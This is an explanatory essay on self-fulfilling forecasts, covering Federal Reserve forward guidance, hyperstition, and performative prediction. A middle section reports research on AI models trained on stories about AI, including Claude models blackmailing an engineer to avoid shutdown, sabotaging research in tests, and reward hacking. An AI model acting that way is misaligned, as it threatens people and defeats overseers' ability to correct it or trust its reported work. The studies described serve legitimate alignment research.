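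He mainly criticized the supposed trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Imagine that unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation is what people expected, and one point lower for every point of unexpected inflation. For 20 years inflation has averaged 2 per cent, and nobody has foreseen its ups and downs. Unemployment has been 4 per cent in years with 3 per cent inflation and 6 per cent in years with 1 per cent. A statistician concludes that each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by a point, so the government aims for 5 per cent inflation and expects 2 per cent unemployment. Workers and firms soon expect the higher inflation, and unemployment returns to 5 per cent.

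Lucas used Muth's assumption of rational expectations, under which people can still be wrong in any given year but don't keep making the same avoidable mistake, so no policy can work by fooling them forever. His critique requires only that people notice the new policy and adjust. Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster had the same problem with his records of past harvests.

### Delphic and Odyssean guidance

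In December 2008, the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee said it expected to keep its interest rate exceptionally low "for some time". In March 2009 it changed this to "an extended period", in August 2011 to at least until mid-2013, and in January 2012 to at least until late 2014. In *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012) asked what the January 2012 wording meant. Charles Evans regularly attended the committee's meetings, but they tried to answer the question using only public information.

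They distinguished two kinds of guidance. *Delphic* guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, is a forecast of the economy and the bank's likely response. *Odyssean* guidance is a commitment. It is named after Odysseus, who had himself tied to his ship's mast so he could not give in to the Sirens' song.

A furniture maker is thinking of building a second workshop. Like everyone else, she expects the slump to last two years and interest rates to rise after that. The central bank then announces that it expects to keep its rate near zero for three years.

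- If she hears a forecast, she concludes that the bank's economists foresee a third year of slump. She will have fewer customers than she thought, so she cancels the workshop.
- If she hears a promise, she still expects customers to return after two years, and now she expects a year of very cheap credit when they do. She starts building.

People expect a low rate in the third year in both cases, so the cost of a three-year loan falls by the same amount. The bank can therefore use unemployment forecasts, but not bond prices, to tell which message people heard. Those forecasts should rise after Delphic guidance of this kind and fall after Odyssean guidance.

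Campbell and his colleagues applied this test to announcements from February 1994 to June 2007. Standard theory implied that when an announcement led traders to expect higher rates, forecasters should expect more unemployment and less inflation. Instead, forecasters lowered their predictions of unemployment for the next three quarters and raised their predictions of inflation. The researchers concluded that forecasters treated a surprise from the Federal Reserve as a sign that its staff knew something good about the economy, perhaps only because the staff were better at interpreting public data. Their estimates for the years after 2007 were too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2017) attributed the puzzling responses entirely to Delphic guidance, but much of the movement in expected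 rates remained unexplained, so some of it could have been a response to commitments.

Other economists doubt that announcements reveal much about the economy. Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson argued in 2018 that they do, because forecasters raised their predictions of economic growth after surprise rate increases. Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson replied in 2023 that forecasters and the Federal Reserve were both reacting to the same public news. For example, if a strong jobs report comes out a week before a meeting, the committee may raise rates by more than traders expected, and forecasters may then raise their predictions because of the report, not the announcement. Once Bauer and Swanson allowed for earlier news, the evidence favoured their explanation. Share prices also tended to fall after surprise increases, which is hard to explain if investors took the increases as good news about the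 economy.

### What investors do with the dots

Since 2012 the Federal Reserve has published a chart called the *dot plot*. Four times a year, members of its rate-setting committee give the interest rate they think appropriate for the end of the current year and each of the next few years, and the chart shows each answer as an anonymous dot. New Zealand's central bank has published a single forecast path for interest rates since 1997.

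The Chicago Fed's *How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?* (2026) measured how much investors' interest rate expectations change when the middle dot differs from what they had predicted in surveys. In releases from 2015 to June 2026, a dot 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point) higher than expected raised the rate implied by market prices by only about 5 basis points that day. The rate would have risen by 25 if investors had taken the dots as firm promises.

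The researchers then controlled for surprises in the committee's growth and inflation forecasts, which were published at the same time. This barely changed the result, so investors seem to learn mainly how the committee would respond to a given state of the economy. That fits Bauer and Swanson's explanation better than the idea that the dots reveal the committee's private information about growth.

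Over the next two quarters investors move further towards the dots. In the researchers' model, market expectations and the committee's own projection both end up about 18 basis points above where they started. The dots therefore predicted the rate to some extent, either because the committee foresaw what it would need to do or because it felt some pressure to follow its published projections. The average path would look the same in both cases. The final figure is also uncertain, with a range about 40 basis points wide.

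### A promise that is tempting to break

Odyssean guidance is meant to help in a slump by promising a boom. Suppose the bank promises to keep its rate at zero in the third year, when the economy will have recovered. People expect cheap credit and good business, so they spend more now. When the third year arrives, a zero rate would push inflation to 3 per cent, while a 2 per cent rate would hold it at the bank's 2 per cent target. The extra spending during the slump has already happened, and raising the rate can't undo it, so the bank has good reason to raise the rate. If people see this in advance, they don't believe the promise and don't spend more.

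Campbell and colleagues point out that a central bank, unlike Odysseus tied to the mast, has only its reputation to hold it to a promise. A promise to keep rates low becomes harder to keep the better it works, because a stronger recovery raises inflation and strengthens the case for raising rates. A bank can limit the harm from keeping its promise by attaching conditions. In 2011, Evans proposed that the committee promise to keep its rate at zero until unemployment fell below 7 per cent or expected inflation rose above 3 per cent.

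The committee adopted a version of this in December 2012, saying it would keep the rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 per cent and forecast inflation was no higher than 2.5 per cent. It dropped these thresholds in March 2014, when unemployment was close to 6.5 per cent, and first raised the rate in December 2015. The earlier forecasts that the rate would stay near zero until at least mid-2013, and then until at least late 2014, therefore both came true, and the rate stayed there for at least a year after each date. But the slow recovery gave the committee little reason to raise the rate sooner, so this doesn't show that it kept a promise it would rather have broken.

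The Bank of England had more trouble with its threshold. In August 2013 it said it would not consider raising its rate until unemployment fell to 7 per cent, which it expected to take about three years. Unemployment nearly reached that level within six months, and the Bank replaced the guidance in February 2014. It still did not raise its rate until 2017.

Economists also disagree about how much a promise can achieve even when people believe it. In the standard model, households spread their spending over time, so spending today depends on today's interest rate and on what they expect to spend next quarter. Next quarter's spending depends in the same way on the quarter after that. A one-quarter cut in interest rates (after inflation) therefore raises today's spending by the same amount whether it happens now or is expected in five years. The distant cut raises total spending more, because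 it raises spending in every quarter until then.

Few economists believe that households behave like this. Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Christina Patterson called the exaggerated effect the "forward guidance puzzle" in a 2012 paper. Households would react less than the model implies if they cannot borrow against future income, don't plan five years ahead, or doubt that the promise will be kept.

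### When people rely too much on a public forecast

A published forecast can also do harm because everybody sees it. In global games, accurate public information made several outcomes possible, but Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 2002 that public information can be harmful even when only one outcome is possible. In their model, people want both to be right about the economy and to act like everyone else. The public forecast helps them guess what others will do, so they give it more weight than its accuracy deserves.

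Suppose each trader's own estimate of a bond's value is typically wrong by $1, and these errors are independent. The central bank also publishes an estimate. Each trader sets his price at a quarter of what he thinks the bond is worth plus three-quarters of the average price he expects others to set.

| Typical error of the public estimate | Weight that would make prices most accurate | Weight traders actually give it | Typical error of a trader's price |
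|---|---|---|---|
| none published | – | – | $1.00 |
| $2.00 | 20% | 50% | $1.12 |
| $1.00 | 50% | 80% | $0.82 |
| $0.50 | 80% | 94% | $0.47 |

Traders rely too much on the public estimate in every row. But the economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that, in the model, publishing can make prices worse than silence would only if the public estimate is less accurate than a typical private one. He thought central banks' information was unlikely to be that bad, and concluded that Morris and Shin's result supported transparency.

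Evidence from the dots partly supports him. Engstrom (2026), in *Anchored to the Dot Plot*, found that at many horizons the dots had smaller errors than surveys of forecasters, statistical models and several market-based measures. The average of a survey usually beats a typical individual forecaster, so the dots probably meet Svensson's condition on the day they come out. But the committee updates them only once a quarter, and forecasters keep relying on them after new data have made them stale. Engstrom concludes that official guidance can make forecasts more accurate on average while slowing people's response to news.

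Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, worries about another effect, which he calls the "hall-of-mirrors problem". Central bankers study market prices to learn what investors know about the economy. If investors mostly copy the bank's forecast, prices reflect the bank's own opinion, which the bank may mistake for independent confirmation. The Chicago Fed's results suggest that investors do not simply copy the forecast, since on the first day they move only a fifth of the way to the committee's number. But they later drift towards it, which is more consistent with Warsh's concern.

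Warsh said in *In Our Time* (2026), a speech at the Jackson Hole conference in August, that guidance in 2021 may have slowed the response to high inflation. In 2020 the committee had said that it expected to keep its rate near zero until employment had recovered fully and inflation was on track to exceed 2 per cent for a time. It did not raise rates until March 2022, after annual American consumer price inflation had reached 7.9 per cent in February. Economists had worried that a central bank would break its promise once the economy recovered, but in this case keeping to the guidance for too long may have done more harm. The committee had also misjudged how long the inflation would last, and that mistake could have delayed the increase even without guidance.

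### The retreat from guidance

The Federal Reserve removed forward guidance from its policy statement at Warsh's first meeting as chairman, in June 2026. Its *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026) shows that some committee members thought guidance unsuitable at that moment, while others opposed it generally. The committee still published its dots, the members' individual interest-rate projections, although Warsh refused to contribute one. A reporter pointed out that nine members' dots showed rates rising by the end of the year and that investors were treating this as guidance. Warsh answered that his colleagues had submitted their projections in pencil and could easily change them.

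The committee published new projections again in September (Federal Reserve, 2026). A task force is reviewing the bank's communications, and Warsh expects most of his task forces to finish by the end of the year. Its leaders are Peter Fisher; Arminio Fraga, who once ran Brazil's central bank; and Mervyn King, who once ran the Bank of England (Federal Reserve, *Communications*, 2026). On 28 October the committee kept its rate at 3.75 to 4 per cent, a quarter of a point higher than in June. Warsh said that day that he did not believe in guidance except in a crisis, and would not discuss what might happen in December, according to the Portuguese news site ECO (*A nova Fed de Warsh*, 2026).

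A central bank still influences expectations when it keeps quiet, because people have to guess the rate to price a loan. Mint's *Warsh is changing the Fed. Its inflation problem remains* quotes an investment manager, Ali Hassan, who thinks the refusal to give guidance could be "self-defeating". Warsh was relying partly on higher market rates to slow inflation, but short-term market rates fell after he declined to say what he would do. This illustrates the problem, though it is only one investor's reading of one day.

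Warsh also declines to publish a rule for how he would react to new data, because he says nobody understands the economy well enough. His critics want more explanation. Money and Banking's *The Fed's Five Task Forces* agrees that talking more doesn't necessarily improve communication, but criticizes the dots as "conclusions with the reasoning removed". Nobody outside the committee can match a member's dot with that member's inflation forecast, so a high dot might mean that the member expects high inflation or is less willing to tolerate it. If members published the two together, investors could read each dot as a conditional forecast and would know when new data had made it out of date.

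Other central banks have tried to avoid forecasting their own decisions. The European Central Bank abandoned its guidance on rates in July 2022, when inflation was high, saying it would decide meeting by meeting. The Bank of England has traditionally based its main forecasts on the interest rates that investors expect, instead of a path of its own. But if those forecasts show inflation ending up below the Bank's 2 per cent target, investors can infer that it considers the expected rates too high. They then expect lower rates, so the forecast's assumption is out of date soon after publication.

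## Can a story about the future be told in order to make it happen?

People act on a central bank's interest-rate forecast partly because the bank sets the rate. A novelist has no such power, but some writers claim that a fictional story can still bring about the future it describes. They call such a story a *hyperstition*.

### Where the idea comes from

Sadie Plant and Nick Land created the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) in the philosophy department at the University of Warwick in 1995. Monoskop's *Cybernetic Culture Research Unit* lists mysticism, numerology, complexity theory and science fiction among the group's sources. Carstens (2009), in *Hyperstition*, asked Land to define hyperstition, and he called it "a positive feedback circuit including culture as a component". Land said that a superstition is merely a false belief, whereas a hyperstition helps to make itself real by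 existing as an idea.

Land gave three examples. A capitalist economy grows stronger or weaker with confidence. The fictional idea of cyberspace attracted investment that turned it into a real technology. And Jews, Christians and Muslims treated Jerusalem as a holy city with a special destiny, and the effort they put into the city gave it one.

The first example works like Merton's bank, on a larger scale. The third resembles Barnes's example of money, since a city is important in history largely because people treat it as important. In the second, nobody had to believe that *Neuromancer*, William Gibson's 1984 novel about cyberspace, was a forecast. Readers only had to want something like cyberspace, or expect that other people would pay for it. A story can also show readers what to build, which a wheat forecast can't do for a grower.

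The testable claim is that a story attracts people, money and imitators, which then make it come true. Land added the stranger claim that the "Old Ones", a name borrowed from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, plant ideas such as cyberspace in human minds from the future. No observation could distinguish an idea planted this way from one that a novelist made up, and the testable claim doesn't depend on the Old Ones. Land conceded that the circumstances in which a fiction becomes true needed further investigation.

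Others have since taken up the word "hyperstition". *Hyperstitional Communication and the Reactosphere* (Zoda, 2021) uses it to analyse how far-right memes spread. HOLO's *Julian Bleecker Traces the Origins of CCRU Coinage ‘Hyperstition’* (2025) quotes a design researcher who finds it useful to think of the word as hype plus superstition.

### Fictional expectations and narrative economics

In *Imagined Futures* (2016), the sociologist Jens Beckert argued that investors, inventors and consumers often face futures whose probabilities nobody can calculate, so they choose a picture of the future and act as if it will come true. He calls these pictures *fictional expectations* because nobody can check them at the time, though they may turn out to be true. A founder who describes a market that doesn't exist yet may attract the money and staff needed to create it. Firms therefore have a reason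 to compete over whose picture people accept.

In *Narrative Economics* (2019), the economist Robert Shiller used a model of epidemics to describe how such stories spread. In the model, the number of people telling a story grows as long as they pass it on faster than they lose interest. Suppose each teller tells two people before losing interest. Once half the population has heard the story, only one of those two people is new to it on average, and the number of tellers begins to fall. One of Shiller's examples is the story that the economist Arthur Laffer drew a curve on a restaurant napkin to show that a tax cut could raise revenue. The story spread widely in the years before the American tax cuts of 1981.

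Shiller tracks stories by counting words in newspapers and books. But a count can rise because a story is changing what people do, or because people are already doing it and want to talk about it.

### Did a novel help to build the internet?

A story might precede an event because it helped to cause the event, because its author saw the event coming, or because something else, such as cheaper computers, inspired both the author and the people who brought the event about. If the story was a cause, those people should have known it before they decided to act, and their work should contain details from it that they had no other reason to choose. The evidence is stronger if similar people who didn't know the story acted differently.

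Land's example of cyberspace fits the timeline poorly. American researchers linked the first computers of the ARPANET, the internet's ancestor, in 1969 and switched it to the communication rules the internet still uses in January 1983, the year before *Neuromancer* appeared. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web in 1989 to help physicists at CERN track their documents. We can explain these developments without Gibson's three-dimensional world of data.

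There is better evidence for a smaller effect. In 1988 John Walker, a founder of the software company Autodesk, proposed a virtual-reality project that he called the Autodesk Cyberpunk Initiative, after Gibson's genre, and promised a doorway into cyberspace. The story clearly led a company to try to imitate it. But the boom of the 1990s was in web pages and online shops, not in virtual reality. The word "cyberspace" may also have made investors keener on the internet, but showing that would require comparing investors who knew the idea with similar ones who did not. On this evidence, the novel caused some imitation but mostly just coincided with the growth of the internet.

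### When the subject of the story reads it

Land's stories work through human readers. But large language models learn from text that includes many stories and essays about artificial intelligence, so they learn from descriptions of systems like themselves. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, suggested that a model trained to predict essays about AIs with bad goals is more likely to adopt bad goals. Researchers call a model *misaligned* if it acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown, so this effect would be *self-fulfilling misalignment*. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner calling the idea "pretty hypothetical".

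Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this directly in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Developers first train a model to predict text (*pretraining*), then train it to behave as an assistant (*post-training*). The researchers pretrained four models that differed only in the text about AI in their pretraining data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), small by commercial standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

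- One model read ordinary web text.
- One read the same kind of text after a filter had removed most documents about AI, along with unfriendly portrayals of other non-human minds. The filter caught about 9 per cent of the main collection.
- One read ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs that behaved badly, which made up about 1 per cent of the total.
- One read ordinary text plus the same proportion of invented documents about AIs that behaved well.

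The invented documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, the assistant designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the assistant. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written the scenarios from articles and textbooks about AI safety. The invented documents covered situations like those in the scenarios based on articles, but not those based on textbooks, so that the researchers could see whether any effect would carry over.

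| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model's results support Turner, because ordinary writing about AI apparently made the models choose worse. The effects of adding stories were less symmetrical than the phrase "self-fulfilling" suggests. Extra stories about bad AIs raised the rate of bad choices by six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones. A model that answered at random would score 50 per cent, so a score of 51 per cent does not show a consistent preference for the bad option. Stories about good AIs had a far larger effect. Many of them describe an AI that considers the bad option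 and explains why it rejects it, so they may work more by teaching the model how to reason about such choices than by predicting how AIs will behave.

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made misaligned choices 34 per cent of the time, and the one trained on stories about good AIs did so 9 per cent of the time. The model trained on extra stories about bad AIs ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target, in which case the stories about bad AIs helped prevent the behaviour they described.

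The main limitation is that picking one of two written answers is very different from acting in the world, and models this small cannot do the more realistic tests. The researchers had the resources for only one training run of each version. They also left out reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which rewards a model for correct solutions, although the leading companies now rely on it heavily.

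### Results from the companies

In a more lifelike experiment, which used invented emails, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives a rate of up to 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4. The Next Web (2026) quotes the company's researchers as believing that the source of this behaviour was internet text "that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

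The technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), argues that Claude's post-training had consisted almost entirely of chats, so when a test put Claude in charge of an email account, it fell back on its pretraining and continued the emails as if they were the start of a dramatic story. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. That fits the explanation, since post-training had shaped the character called Claude and not AIs in general.

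Anthropic then trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behaved admirably, most of which had nothing to do with blackmail. A large set of these stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm. This is good evidence that stories can improve a model, but weaker evidence that stories about evil AIs caused the blackmail, since good stories could reduce it even if something else caused it. To show that, Anthropic would have to remove the stories about evil AIs from the training data and see whether the blackmail stopped. Tice and colleagues did remove such stories, but their models were too small for the blackmail test.

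OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is less encouraging. The researchers took a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, trained it on similar documents after pretraining (a stage called *midtraining*), and then imitated the rest of a commercial training process. The documents affected behaviour in tests that closely resembled them. In chats, documents about good AIs and documents about bad AIs improved behaviour by about the same amount. In tests where the model had to act on its own, neither kind made a difference, and further reinforcement learning mattered more than either.

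The chat result fits poorly with the idea of a self-fulfilling story. If the idea were right, a model's behaviour should depend on which story it reads, just as the wheat price depends on which number the economist publishes. If good and bad stories have the same effect, that effect must come from something other than what they predict. Perhaps reading anything about AI misbehaviour helps a model recognise the subject, and post-training then shapes how it behaves.

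In other experiments the content did matter. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical later training and found that they could adopt different values depending on which description of their intended character they had read first. But a model can learn to talk like a document without being guided by it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned more generally. Documents describing reward hacking as acceptable made models speak well of it but did not prevent the wider misalignment. Jose and Stastny found that documents worked predictably when they introduced a new association, but badly when they had to override an old one.

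*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes similarly mixed results. In one study it cites, the effects tended to disappear when models were trained to reason, and in another they were weaker when the models had to resist active pressure.

### The case for not worrying

AI Futures Project writes scenarios about AI, and *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* is its reply to people who want it to stop writing them. The group argues that post-training shapes a model far more than pretraining does, and points out that Claude does not behave like the Terminator. It accepts that an Anthropic experiment found that Claude was more likely to reward-hack after being trained on invented documents that described it doing so. But the effect fell sharply after every kind of later training that addressed behaviour.

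The blackmail results weaken the point about the Terminator, since they suggest that a model can fall back on its pretraining data where post-training has not prepared it. The developers did largely fix the problem, as the group would expect, but it is less certain how long such fixes last. *Alignment Pretraining*, a post by Tice's team, reports that the models' rates of misaligned choices moved back towards their earlier levels after further training on harmless material.

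AI Futures Project also calls its own writing a drop in the ocean, and arithmetic supports this. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of stories about bad AIs, roughly 40,000 long novels, and the rate rose by at most six points. A company that wants to use stories to shape its model has a much easier task, because it chooses what the model reads and when. In the same experiments, 500 million tokens of stories about good AIs, added at the end of pretraining, worked almost as well as ten times as many spread throughout. Some of the stories came from a group called Hyperstition, which collects them for this purpose.

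Turner does not want people to stop writing either. After Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project objected that readers might blame the pessimists, Turner added a note to his essay asking for changes to how developers train AI, not to what people say about it. Another commenter, in the discussion under *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, argued that silence would make sense only if such writing were the sole danger in the training data and nobody had yet produced any. Stories about dangerous AI have existed since at least 1968, when the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* featured a murderous computer, HAL.

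## Can a forecaster learn to be right about a world that reacts?

Companies regularly retrain their predictive models on data that their earlier predictions may have helped to produce. Suppose a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, so the bank charges her a higher interest rate. The higher payments make her more likely to default. If she does, her default goes into the data for the bank's next model and seems to confirm the old model's rating. Other applicants may find out what the model looks at and change their payment habits before they apply, so that the old signs of a reliable borrower no longer predict who will repay.

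Developers usually treated such changes as a nuisance and retrained the model whenever its accuracy dropped. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues analyzed what happens when the model itself causes the changes, and under what conditions the retraining can end.

### Models that change their own data

A predictive model is a rule with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a developer tunes to minimize the rule's errors on a set of data. Normally the data stay the same whichever parameters she picks. Perdomo and colleagues write θ (theta) for the parameters and replace the fixed data with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the population of cases and outcomes that would result if an institution used the model with parameters θ. The map works like the response function R, but returns a whole population instead of a single outcome.

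In their credit-scoring simulation, for example, loan applicants can change some details, such as how many credit lines they have open, but not others, such as their age. Larger changes take more effort, and each applicant makes the ones that are worth it. The changes don't affect applicants' chances of repaying, so D(θ) varies only in the details the bank sees.

The *loss* is the penalty for an error, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

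PR(θ) = the average of loss(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice because a new model changes both the predictions and the cases. "The best model" can therefore mean two things:

- A model is *performatively stable* if no rival has a lower average loss on the data that this model's use produces.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if no rival has a lower performative risk, where each rival is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

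Retraining a stable model on the data it has produced gives the same model. The model is a fixed point of retraining, just as a self-consistent forecast is a fixed point of R.

### When retraining settles down

Suppose a banking app shows all its customers the same forecast of their average balance at the end of the month. If the forecast is θ dollars, the average turns out to be 50 + εθ. With ε = 0.5, each extra dollar in the forecast leads customers to save another 50 cents on average. If ε is negative, a higher forecast leads them to spend more. The developers don't know that customers react to the forecast. Each month they publish the previous month's average, which is the forecast with the lowest squared error on the latest data.

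| Month | Forecast if ε = 0.5 | Forecast if ε = −0.5 | Forecast if ε = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 2 | $75 | $25 | −$10 |
| 3 | $87.50 | $37.50 | $62 |
| 4 | $93.75 | $31.25 | −$24.40 |
| 5 | $96.88 | $34.38 | $79.28 |
| Self-consistent forecast | **$100** | **$33.33** | **$22.73** |

With ε = 0.5 or −0.5, the forecasts approach the self-consistent forecast. With ε = −1.2, a self-consistent forecast still exists, but each new forecast is further from it, and the app soon predicts large overdrafts one month and large savings the next.

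Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable model if three conditions hold and ε is smaller than γ/β:

- The loss is *γ-strongly convex*. Plotted against the parameters, it is shaped like a bowl, and its slope rises by at least γ for each unit the parameters move. The bowl therefore has one lowest point and no flat bottom.
- The loss is *β-smooth*. Its slope changes by at most β when either the parameters or the data move by one unit.
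- The distribution map is *ε-sensitive*. When the parameters move by one unit, the data move by at most ε. To measure how far the data move, imagine each population as a pile of earth, and take the average distance you would have to carry the earth to turn one pile into the other.

For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the limit is 1. The banking app's forecasts therefore settle down if customers react by less than a dollar, in either direction, to each one-dollar change in the forecast.

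The proof compares two models whose parameters differ by some distance d.

1. Because the map is ε-sensitive, the data that the two models produce differ by at most εd.
2. The developer retrains on each set of data, which gives her two bowls. Because the loss is β-smooth, their slopes differ by at most βεd at any point.
3. The bottom of a bowl is where its slope is zero. Since each slope rises by at least γ per unit, the two bottoms can be at most βεd/γ apart.

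So each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero, and a theorem of the Polish mathematician Stefan Banach shows that there is exactly one stable model and that retraining converges to it from any starting point. With ε = 0.5, the gap between the app's forecast and $100 shrinks from $50 to $25 to $12.50. With ε = −1.2, the gap grows by a fifth every month.

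These conditions are stricter than those of the 1954 theorems, but they let the forecaster find the correct forecast without knowing how people react.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions isn't met. If the loss is linear instead of bowl-shaped, the best model is always at one end of the permitted range. A tiny change in the data can move it to the other end, so the model may switch between the two ends forever as it is retrained, however weakly people react.

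But these statements describe the worst case, and a developer can sometimes do better by making smaller corrections. Suppose customers react with ε = −1.2 and the developer moves the forecast only halfway towards the previous month's average. The forecast goes from $50 to $20, $23 and $22.70, which is almost exactly right. Full corrections overshoot because customers react against the forecast. Palacio-Vera's water savers settled down for the same reason when they corrected only part of their error. With ε = 1.2, half-corrections would not help, because each higher forecast raises balances by even more and the forecast keeps rising.

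Real developers also see only a sample of the data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that with enough fresh cases in every round, the model still ends up close to the stable one if ε is below half of γ/β. The number of cases their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of inputs about each person, so the guarantee is of little practical use for a model with dozens of inputs.

### When the stable forecast is the worst one

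A newspaper publishes a forecast, p, of the chance that a new theatre will survive its first year. Lenders and audiences respond to the forecast, so the actual chance becomes 0.2 + 0.6p. The forecast is correct only if p is 50 per cent.

| Published forecast | Actual chance of survival | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.24 |
| 50% | **50%** | **0.25** |
| 75% | 65% | 0.24 |
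| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The forecast that matches the actual chance has the largest expected error. If p is the forecast and q is the actual chance, the expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event and is largest when q is 50 per cent. The second comes from publishing the wrong chance. A forecast of 100 per cent is 20 points too high, which adds 0.04 to the error, but it makes the theatre's survival less uncertain, which reduces the error by 0.09.

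Retraining leads to the worst forecast. If the newspaper starts at 90 per cent and then always publishes the survival rate that followed its previous forecast, its forecasts fall to 74, 64 and 59 per cent and approach 50.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that this can happen with an ordinary loss. Their example has a single stable model, and its performative risk is the highest of any model by an arbitrarily large margin. Retraining leads to this model whenever ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β. For the theatre, these limits are 0.5 and 1, and ε is 0.6. They compare a stable model to a person in an online echo chamber, where a group that his own posts helped assemble confirms his ideas.

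Weaker reactions reverse the result. If the theatre's chance were 0.3 + 0.4p, the self-consistent forecast would still be 50 per cent with an error of 0.25, but forecasting 0 or 100 per cent would give a larger error of 0.30. At exactly 0.25 + 0.5p, every forecast has the same error. Miller and colleagues showed that half of γ/β is a general threshold. Below it, if the distribution map meets one further condition, the performative risk is bowl-shaped, so a developer can find the optimal model by moving downhill.

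A stable model is also close to an optimal one when reactions are very weak. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between the two is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when the outcome changes by one unit. For yes-or-no events and squared error, L is 1 and γ is 2, so the limit is ε. If ε is 0.05, the stable forecast is within five percentage points of the optimal one. For the theatre the limit is 60 points, which doesn't help the newspaper, because no forecast is more than 50 points from the stable one.

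In the banking app, unlike the theatre, customers' balances are equally spread out around their average whatever the forecast, so the developers cannot make them more predictable by pushing them up or down. The self-consistent forecast is therefore also the optimal one, even when ε = −1.2 and retraining never finds it. For such cases, Miller and colleagues recommend that developers instead try out several models, use the results to estimate how people respond, and calculate the best model from that estimate.

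For the app, two months would be enough to find the self-consistent forecast if nothing else affected the balances. A forecast of $50 led to an average balance of −$10, and a forecast of −$10 led to one of $62. Lowering the forecast by $60 raised the average by $72, which gives a slope of −1.2 and a self-consistent forecast of $22.73. This calculation only works if the relationship between forecast and average balance is a straight line. If it curves, a forecast of $22.73 may not lead to an average balance of $22.73.

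Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, point out that an optimal model is also harder to recognise than a stable one. To check that a model is stable, a developer retrains it on the data produced by its deployment and sees whether it changes. To check that it is optimal, she has to know how well every other model would have done on the data that its own deployment would have produced.

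### Passing every reasonable test

In the cases so far, people's reactions have changed gradually with the forecast, but institutions often act on a cut-off. Some American school districts predict each pupil's chance of graduating, and counsellors give extra help to those whose chance is below a fixed level. Two pupils with nearly identical forecasts can then have quite different prospects, because only one of them gets the help.

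A forecaster who randomises can still be calibrated in such cases. Perdomo showed that the forecaster can learn to be calibrated efficiently, without knowing how people react. The proof assumes that a forecast changes only the outcome, not the facts about the person that the forecaster used to make it. It also assumes that one person's forecast does not affect another's outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the second assumption fails in a school with few counsellors, because helping one pupil leaves less time for another.

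The forecaster's critics can test him by giving each of his errors a weight and checking whether the weighted average is close to zero. If all the weights are equal, this tests whether he is right on average. If errors about girls get a weight of 1 and errors about boys get 0, it tests whether he is right on average about girls. A forecaster who passes such tests for many groups at once is *multicalibrated*.

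One method that Perdomo uses comes from Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, who published it in 2005. Before each forecast, the forecaster does the following:

1. For every number he could publish, he adds up his past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to occasions when he published a similar number about a similar person.
2. If the total is positive even for the highest possible number, his forecasts have been too low, so he publishes the highest number. If it is negative even for the lowest, he publishes the lowest.
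3. Otherwise he publishes a number for which the total is zero.

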